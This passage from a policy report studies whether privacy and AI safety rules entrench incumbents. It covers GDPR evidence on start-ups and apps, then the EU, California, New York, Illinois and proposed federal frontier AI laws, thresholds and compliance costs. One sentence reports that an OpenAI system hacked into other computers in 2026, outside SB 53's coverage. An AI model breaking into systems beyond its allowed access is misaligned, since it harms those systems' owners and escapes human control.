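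The evidence that the GDPR made it harder for young European companies to raise money is therefore fairly strong, at least for 2018 and 2019. None of these studies measured incumbents' sales, prices or market shares, so the link to entrenchment is a guess. Fewer funded start-ups should mean fewer challengers to Google and Facebook, especially in consumer services. But most start-ups fail, many successful ones are bought by an incumbent, and some of the lost ventures may have had business models that the law was meant to discourage.

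### Apps that left and apps that never came

Google charges developers a single $25 fee to publish on its Play Store, so the store is a good place to look for entrants with little money. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps there from July 2016 to October 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter of the GDPR deadline. The store lost a third of its apps within about a year. The number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

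The apps that left had only about 3 per cent of all usage, so their users probably lost little and larger developers had few customers to pick up. The fall in new apps could matter much more, because developers cannot reliably tell beforehand which apps will succeed. Before the law, developers launched roughly 200,000 apps a quarter, of which about 10,000 reached 100,000 installations within a year. If success were pure luck, the 47 per cent fall in launches would leave 5,300 successful apps. The number of successful apps in fact fell by 40 per cent, which would leave 6,000, so developers had some foresight, but not much. Using a model of how users switch between apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

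Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) think the study mistook a clean-up by Google for an effect of the law. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March, two months before the GDPR deadline. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store hardly changed that spring, although the GDPR applied there too. Many of the apps Google removed may have been copies of paid apps with added trackers, which few people would miss.

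Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and judged that they came too early or too late to explain the exits, but they do not discuss this clean-up. Their other evidence does not settle whether the law or the clean-up caused the exits. Apps that asked for sensitive data, such as a phone's location, were about twice as likely to leave as those that did not, but Google was also removing apps that took such data without a privacy policy. Of the apps made in the EU, 42 per cent left within a year, while the figure ranged from 38 to 50 per cent in six countries outside it, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law affected apps worldwide, but a clean-up by Google would have produced the same pattern.

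The evidence is stronger for new apps, because launches fell by about half on Apple's store as well. In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers by the same researchers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. However, launches on both stores had begun to fall in 2017, when Apple also tightened its rules against apps built from templates. The GDPR probably discouraged many new apps, but fewer than the 47 per cent figure suggests.

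Apps launched after the deadline had more users on average, as one would expect if higher costs deterred less promising projects. The study does not report whether large developers gained at the expense of small ones. Its estimate of consumers' losses also excludes any benefit from privacy, as the researchers acknowledge. There was some benefit, since the share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

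### What data costs a small firm

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) studies companies in all the main industries, using customer records for 2015 to 2021 from one of the largest cloud computing providers. It covers about 37,000 firms that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States, and compares European firms with American ones in the same industry that had used the cloud about as much. Two years after the GDPR compliance deadline, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computing than the comparison implied.

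A company that cuts its storage more than its computing, when its provider's prices have not changed, acts as if data had become more expensive. They estimate the implied increase at 22 per cent on average. It falls with the number of employees, from 29 per cent for the smallest fifth of firms to 27, 23, 19 and then 14 per cent for the largest fifth.

This is the clearest evidence that the GDPR burdens small firms more than large ones, but the cost increases are modest. Data is a small share of most companies' spending, so production costs rose by 0.6 per cent in software and 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. If the effect varies with size among software firms as it does among all firms, costs rose by about 0.8 per cent for the smallest and 0.4 per cent for the largest. A difference of 0.4 percentage points would rarely decide whether an entrant survives. The extra cost to all EU firms in the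 industries studied is an estimated €18.1 billion a year.

The estimate covers only costs that grow with the amount of data, such as security and answering customers' requests. It leaves out fixed compliance costs, such as appointing a data protection officer, which are the most likely to entrench incumbents. The only evidence on fixed costs comes from surveys, in which spending ranges from $1.7 million at small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million at large ones. The lower figure would be 3.4 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 million, and the higher figure would be 0.14 per cent at one with revenue of $50 billion. However, the surveys covered different kinds of firm, and a business with little personal data would spend far less.

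The sample also excludes multinationals, such as Google and Facebook. It has no new entrants because every firm had to be a customer well before the deadline. The method treats any unexplained cut in storage as a sign of higher costs. A shop that deleted old customer records it had never used would therefore be counted as facing higher data costs, although it had done what the law wanted at almost no loss to itself.

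### Consumers who refuse

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) measures how a tracking company fared once the GDPR let people refuse to be tracked. It uses records from an intermediary that serves online travel sites, with countries outside the law's reach as the comparison. The intermediary saw 12.5 per cent fewer consumers after the GDPR, but it could track the remaining ones for longer and advertisers valued them more highly, which made up for part of the loss. An early draft put the increase in tracking at 8 per cent, according to MLex's *Columbia, MIT economists find GDPR makes some consumers easier to track online* (2020).

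The explanation is that privacy-conscious people were already avoiding tracking before the law by deleting their cookies. Imagine ten shoppers who each visit a travel site four times, two of whom delete their cookies after every visit. The site records eight returning customers and eight strangers who seem to come only once, and has to guess which group each visitor belongs to. If those two shoppers can refuse tracking instead, the eight apparent strangers disappear from the records, leaving eight customers whose habits the site knows. Refusal therefore gives some people more privacy but makes those who accept tracking easier to predict.

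A consent rule does not necessarily deprive a company of the data it depends on. An incumbent that loses 12.5 per cent of its users but still has millions may be harmed very little, while a small firm with the same percentage loss may have too few users left to make useful predictions. The study covers only one company in one industry, so it cannot compare the effects on large and small firms.

Some researchers found smaller effects, or none, outside advertising. Zhuo and colleagues studied agreements between internet networks to carry each other's traffic and found no short-term difference between countries with and without the GDPR. Lefrere and colleagues found that European media sites used fewer tracking tools but published about as much content as before. But Frey and Presidente, who studied company accounts, found that profits fell at firms exposed to the law, most of all at small technology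 companies. Nearly all this research measures the law's costs, and Demirer and colleagues call the privacy benefits difficult to quantify and do not try to do so. The research therefore cannot show whether the law's benefits outweighed its costs.

### Slow cases and large fines

The data in the main comparisons end by early 2020, before regulators imposed their largest fines. The studies therefore measure how firms and investors reacted to the prospect of enforcement, when nobody knew how strict it would be.

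Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads the company's cross-border cases. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft have their main EU bases in Ireland, and Amazon has its in Luxembourg, so regulators in two small countries became responsible for most of the largest American technology companies. Regulators elsewhere can object to a draft decision, and a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute.

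The arrangement was slow. On 25 May 2018, the day the law took effect, the campaign group noyb filed complaints about how Facebook and Instagram obtained users' agreement to personalised advertising. Ireland announced its decisions in January 2023, with fines of €390 million, after the board had rejected its view that the practice was largely lawful. The French regulator took only eight months to fine Google €50 million over a similar complaint about accounts on Android phones, because it decided that Google did not yet have a main EU base under the law. The board also made Ireland raise its proposed fine for Meta's WhatsApp, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million.

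Critics suspected Ireland of protecting companies that employ thousands of people there. If they were right, the industry had captured the enforcement of a law whose text it had failed to control. The overruled draft decisions are consistent with that suspicion, but also with a cautious agency that expected to defend each decision in court against some of the richest companies in the world. Showing capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard would require evidence that the companies caused the leniency.

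Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines, worth over €3 billion in total. Two of them, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023 and €746 million for Amazon, account for almost €2 billion. Meta's fine equaled about four days of its revenue in the previous year, and Amazon's less than one day. A quarter of the published fines were under €2,000 and fell on small businesses. For a restaurant that takes in €500,000 a year, a €2,000 fine is about a day and a half of revenue, a larger share than Amazon's fine.

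The cases led Meta to stop claiming that users had accepted personalised advertising as part of their contract, and to begin selling Europeans a subscription without adverts in November 2023. Its market position changed much less, since its worldwide revenue still grew by 16 per cent that year. Revenue might have grown faster without the fines, but there is no sign that they opened the market to an entrant.

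### Simplifying the law

The EU is trying to make the GDPR cheaper to comply with. The existing law exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping detailed records of how they use data, but the exceptions are so wide that few benefit. In May 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption to organisations with fewer than 750 employees, unless their use of data carried a high risk. Firms between the two limits are close to the size at which Trebbi and Zhang found the heaviest compliance burden in the United States. The higher limit would give companies approaching 750 employees a reason to stop growing, but a weak one, because keeping records costs little.

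A broader package, the Digital Omnibus, followed in November 2025 and would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and other laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission promoted it as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR alone costs more than three times that amount every year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because their estimate includes the cost of keeping data secure, which no simplification would remove.

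The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that national governments had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. They still had to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. According to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the governments' position would also clarify the rules for data from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers, and change how companies report security incidents. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a critical account on the German site netzpolitik.org, reports that the governments also want to let companies use personal data to train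 AI.

Few people like the EU's deregulation. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found in July that industry thought it too slow and digital rights groups thought it went too far. The Swedish business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that governments are retreating from simplifying the GDPR. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argues that only a few of the Commission's provisions would simplify anything and that more of them would work against the Commission's stated aims.

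Most of these changes would apply to companies of every size, so they would not necessarily help entrants. A shorter form saves a small firm more, relative to its revenue, than it saves Google. But permission to train AI on personal data is worth most to the incumbents, which already hold the most of it.

### A late law and its early predecessor

Google and Facebook already led online advertising when the GDPR took effect, yet it is often the first example in arguments against regulating early. Some of its costs came from being late. Companies had to rebuild products and databases designed under looser rules, and some developers withdrew old apps that would have cost more to upgrade than they earned. Start-ups often depended on the large platforms to tell them how to comply, and Jia and colleagues point out that many platforms announced their approach only around the deadline. A rule introduced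 before there are dominant platforms cannot make start-ups depend on them for this guidance.

The GDPR findings that apply to early rules are those on firm size and uncertainty. In a young market, small firms would also find it harder to pay for lawyers and data protection officers, and investors would be at least as nervous about a law that no court had yet interpreted. But the firms that benefit from those costs would be incumbents from neighbouring markets, or whichever start-up had raised the most money.

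Europe regulated personal data early, with a 1995 directive that governments had to apply by October 1998, a month after Google's founding and more than five years before Facebook's. American companies went on to lead European markets in search and social media under this law, so it did not prevent concentration. It probably did little to cause it either, because weak enforcement made the law a small barrier to entrants. Still, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found that a related 2002 directive made online advertising less effective in Europe, so privacy rules of that period had some effect.

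The text of the 1995 Data Protection Directive lasted better than its enforcement. The GDPR kept the directive's broad definition of personal data and its six legal grounds for using such data with few changes, even though members of the European Parliament had proposed thousands of amendments by early 2013. Legislators had settled these basic terms before the companies with most to lose from them existed. That is some support for acting early, but the two laws differ in strictness as well as date, so comparing them can't show how a strict privacy law would have affected Google in 1998.

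## The first frontier AI laws and who shaped them, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like OpenAI. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. This would have been approval regulation, like the certificates that kept new airlines off the trunk routes for forty years. He also said the senators should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects below that level.

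Critics thought OpenAI, the market leader, wanted licensing in order to keep out competitors. It already tested its models before release, so a licence would probably have cost it less than it cost a newcomer. But its lobbying in Europe does not fit that explanation well. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to classify general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. Two senators put a licensing scheme in the outline of a bill that September, but Congress never voted on one. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get approval before releasing a model. None of the laws that followed requires a licence.

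### Europe's late fight over general-purpose models

The European Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use. A program that ranked job applicants, for example, was high-risk and carried heavy duties. This scheme fitted chatbots badly because they have thousands of possible uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore voted to add Article 28b, which covered foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt for their own products. Article 28b would have required every developer of a foundation model to test it with independent experts, keep technical documents for ten years and register the model with the EU, with no exception for small firms or open-source releases.

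That November, with negotiators close to finishing, the governments of France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead. France had a start-up to protect, the Paris company Mistral. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts, two of whom independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official. O had been known as a critic of the technology industry, but he co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Another interviewee described companies trying to widen the open-source exemption and raise the threshold for the strictest duties.

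That threshold depends on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Proposals at the time ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations, according to *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted strict rules. The December 2023 deal set the threshold at 10²⁵. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Above the threshold, they must also evaluate their models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

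The best-documented lobbying for lighter rules in this dispute came from Mistral, an entrant with its own government's support. It is hard to say how much Mistral achieved, because the three governments wanted European competitors to the American companies anyway, and the American companies were also resisting rules on general-purpose models.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, inspect models,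 order recalls and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's veto and second attempt

California tried a stricter law first. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it would also have put duties on the auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

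OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and punishing companies mainly for harm they had caused rather than for inadequate precautions. Wiener accepted several of these changes, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trained large models, supported the bill.

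Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with its goals but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025). His objection uses Collingridge's point that regulators know too little about a technology in its early stages as a reason to wait. He also worried that a cost-based threshold would miss small models that were just as dangerous.

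Governor Newsom appointed a group of experts, who produced the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around their recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. The law requires disclosure but sets no safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report before releasing it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

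SB 53 became weaker on its way through the legislature. The July 2025 version required yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law requires none. In September the committee wrote that the bill had changed since July "to address opposition concerns". An earlier version also let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, while under the final one a state department can only recommend changes. Late amendments narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, which now covers mainly staff whose job is to manage critical risks, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

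The Senate committee lists eight opponents of SB 53, all business associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. The supporters were mostly AI safety groups, unions and campaigners, with a few small AI companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, but the committee lists no frontier developer as a supporter or opponent. In Yandle's terms, many supporters were Baptists, who back regulation on moral grounds, and at most one, Anthropic, was a bootlegger, who backs it for private gain.

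### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, had proposed third-party audits and whistleblower protections, but both were removed before the vote. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it with the text of California's law. After negotiations with Bores, she signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

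The amendments to New York's frontier AI law removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fines by 90% from what the legislature had passed, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The final law leaves out distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one, though the original bill covered them. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a fee on large developers to fund the regulator. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

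Illinois then went further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, after both chambers had passed it almost unanimously (CBS News, *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*). The law uses the same thresholds as California's but is the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

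| Law | Coverage threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; above the line, testing and incident reports | 3% of revenue or €15 million | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | 10% of the cost of computing power, later 30% | Vetoed |
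| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework and reports, incident reports | $1 million | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a fee | $1 million, later $3 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus audits | $1 million, later $3 million | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

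For a company with $10 billion in revenue, California's maximum fine is about an hour's sales. These laws therefore work mostly through publicity.

### What the companies wanted

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, research and civil society. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought building barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps most firms out. Another thought AI companies had not yet earned enough from their products to want protection. That is no longer a good reason now that OpenAI takes in billions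 of dollars a year.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The debate had produced almost no law by then, so the study is better evidence of how companies tried to influence policy than of whether they succeeded. The most common method, mentioned in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, such as telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race. Direct advocacy was mentioned in 13. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. One interviewee reported that companies took part in 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior European Commission officials registered that year.

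Companies later spent heavily on elections too. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the opposing side.

All this money bought access and attention, but the changes in the drafts show what companies got. Nearly all of the documented changes made the rules lighter. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. Facebook's 2021 proposal for conditional immunity under Section 230 is an exception, but the state laws mostly support the claim.

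Lobbying for lighter rules can still hurt smaller firms. One of Wei and colleagues' European interviewees described companies asking lawmakers to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. Deployers are often start-ups, and each would have to test a model that it did not build and cannot look inside. Thousands of them would each pay a fixed cost to spare the developer from paying one.

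Anthropic's support for SB 53 and OpenAI's change of attitude are the likeliest cases of raising rivals' costs. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress turn the three state laws into a federal one and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might want this because it can write its existing practices into law, avoid new spending, and force competitors up to the same level. SB 53's backers argued that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which matches the staffer's description. But small firms are exempt from most of the duties, so the only rivals such a law can burden are other very large companies that take less care.

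By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the removal of audits from SB 53 is the strongest evidence of capture. The governor's experts had recommended independent assessment of risks, which provides a definition of the public interest that industry did not write. The July draft required independent audits, but the final text dropped them after business groups objected. This would be a weak form of corrosive capture, since the remaining duties still seem better for the public than no law. The loss was also smaller than it looks. The audits would not have started until 2030, because the legislature thought the auditing industry was too new to do the work sooner. Illinois has since required audits from 2028.

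The narrowing had consequences within a year. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when an OpenAI system hacked into other computers in 2026. Wiener considers that gap a mistake.

### What compliance costs

No developer has published what it spends to comply with these laws, so all the figures are advance estimates. The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the strictest text under consideration in 2023. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation and a quality management system.

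| Training compute | Investment needed to build the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Compliance behaves like a fixed cost here. Investment rises 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles. As a share of investment, the compliance cost is therefore about nineteen times as large for the smallest model as for the largest, though it is still little more than 1 per cent.

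The memo makes the share look smaller by counting the full price of chips that a developer can reuse. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million, and €1.4 million is roughly 1.5 per cent of that. The Future Society also wanted legislators to adopt the rules, so its estimate of five people for a few months may be too low.

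Estimates from people who dislike the rules are similar in size. Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. His 2025 paper, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examines a 2024 proposal by the US Commerce Department to make frontier developers report to it every quarter. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Three trade associations called this estimate much too low.

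*Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) reports estimates that Rinehart then got from three chatbots, which put the compliance hours for New York's bill at between 1,070 and 2,810 in the first year. Chatbot guesses are poor evidence, and these were based on a draft that still included audits. But even 2,810 hours at $395 each, the highest rate in Rinehart's earlier article, come to $1.1 million, or about 1 per cent of the cost of a $100 million model. Rinehart describes the burden as roughly one full-time employee.

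The cost of training is a far higher barrier to entry than compliance, and it has grown quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $2.1 million for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. If a company can raise $100 million to train a model, another million for compliance is unlikely to stop it. In biotechnology, delay did much more damage than paperwork, and these laws do not require anyone to wait for permission.

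### Who is above the line

The thresholds catch few companies now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the first model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's lower threshold, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed them to "a handful of companies".

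A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations covers more firms each year as computing power gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. They found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number, around 15 models a year. With a fixed threshold, a rule initially aimed at the leaders would gradually reach entrants too. The $500 million revenue test in the American laws delays this for most of the duties.

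The thresholds can also miss the models they were meant to cover. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute, so Epoch AI's counts may also be too high. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above the threshold, and a company that had never trained one would have no obligations under the law, however capable its models were. This exemption helps efficient entrants, but it no longer separates weak models from strong ones.

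The laws vary in how they treat developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The EU exempts them from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, but the European think tank interface notes that the copyright duties apply regardless. SB 1047 alarmed them most because nobody can shut down a copy that someone else is running, although Wiener limited the shutdown duty to models still under the developer's control. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights but hardly needs one, since an open-weight developer can publish a safety framework as easily as anyone else. New York left out distilled models, which helps developers who build small open models by imitating large ones.

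### What start-ups told Congress

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025) collects letters from a hearing held the day before the vote. In one, several dozen founders warned that "an inconsistent 50-state patchwork of laws will break startups" and counted more than 600 state AI bills that year.

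Engine, the start-up lobby group, submitted two estimates of what the AI Act would cost a firm. An EU-funded estimate was over $200,000 at first and nearly $80,000 a year afterwards, while a think tank estimated an initial cost of almost half a million dollars. An early start-up has about $50,000 a month to spend, so even the lower initial cost would use up about four months of its budget. Engine also reported that start-ups pay between $15,000 and $60,000 each time a state adds or changes a privacy law.

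These costs are serious for a small firm but have little to do with frontier AI. The European estimates date from 2021, before the AI Act had any rules on general-purpose models, and concern high-risk uses such as hiring. The founders who signed the letter run companies such as Pills2Me, Speeko and Websites4Everyone, which sell products that use AI. New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The three frontier laws also closely resemble one another, because Hochul insisted on California's text and Illinois copied both.

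The pause would have covered every kind of state AI law, sparing the founders from rules on hiring software and the largest developers from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The big companies could therefore argue for it by pointing to small firms that the frontier laws did not cover. In Yandle's theory, campaigners usually supply the moral argument, but here start-ups did. Attorneys general, state legislators and consumer groups wrote to oppose the pause, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

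### Too early to measure competition

Nobody can yet tell whether these laws have changed competition. California's has been in force for less than a year, the Commission has had its powers for four months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. Heavy investment in AI over the same period would also hide a small effect. Economists could compare companies just above and just below $500 million in revenue, as they have done with other thresholds, but too few frontier developers are near that size for a useful comparison. They could also look for models trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, but better training methods would produce some of those even without the laws.

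The cost estimates also cover only duties to publish, test and report. In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Such limits would cost the leading companies far more than transparency reports do. The threshold the legislature chose would determine whether the limits also held back firms trying to catch up.

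## Proposals for a US federal law on frontier AI in 2026

Congress began serious work on frontier AI in June 2026, when California's law was in force and New York's governor had signed her state's. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the events of that month's first week. The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June, and OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law the next day. That week, Altman also met congressional leaders, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill.

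The administration wanted a national law partly to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers for a bill that would preempt many of them. The June order did not make safety testing compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it should require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

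### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covered subjects from teacher training to mail fraud. According to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft's part on frontier AI would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, as in California, and hire an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would have checked whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

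On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill (House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. Everyone who has trained such a model, or started to, would have to publish a report on each new one by its release and notify the government of a serious incident within 72 hours. Two higher tiers would carry additional duties.

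The bill defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that meets minimum federal requirements, register with the Commerce Department every year and pay a fee. It must also hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows its framework. The bill doesn't let the department turn down a company that files the form and pays, so registration isn't approval regulation.

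Only "very large" developers, those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period, need a licensed evaluator. To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its test methods for approval. It can lose the licence if those methods become obsolete, or if a model it passed turns out to be inadequately protected and it gave no warning of the fault. It reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

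The developer still chooses and pays its evaluator, as companies do with financial auditors. The bill also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing a licence is therefore the main incentive for evaluators to be honest.

### Which firms fall in which tier

The table applies the June draft and the FRONTIER Act to five invented firms, each of which has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

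| Firm | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $40 billion | $60 billion | Licensed evaluator | Licensed evaluator |
| Fast-growing challenger | $3 billion | $6 billion | Licensed evaluator | Yearly audit |
| Young company with its first customers | $300 million | $1.5 billion | Reports only | Yearly audit |
| Research company with nothing to sell | none | $3 billion | Reports only | Reports only |
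| Bank that trained one model | $60 billion | $400 million | Licensed evaluator | Reports only |

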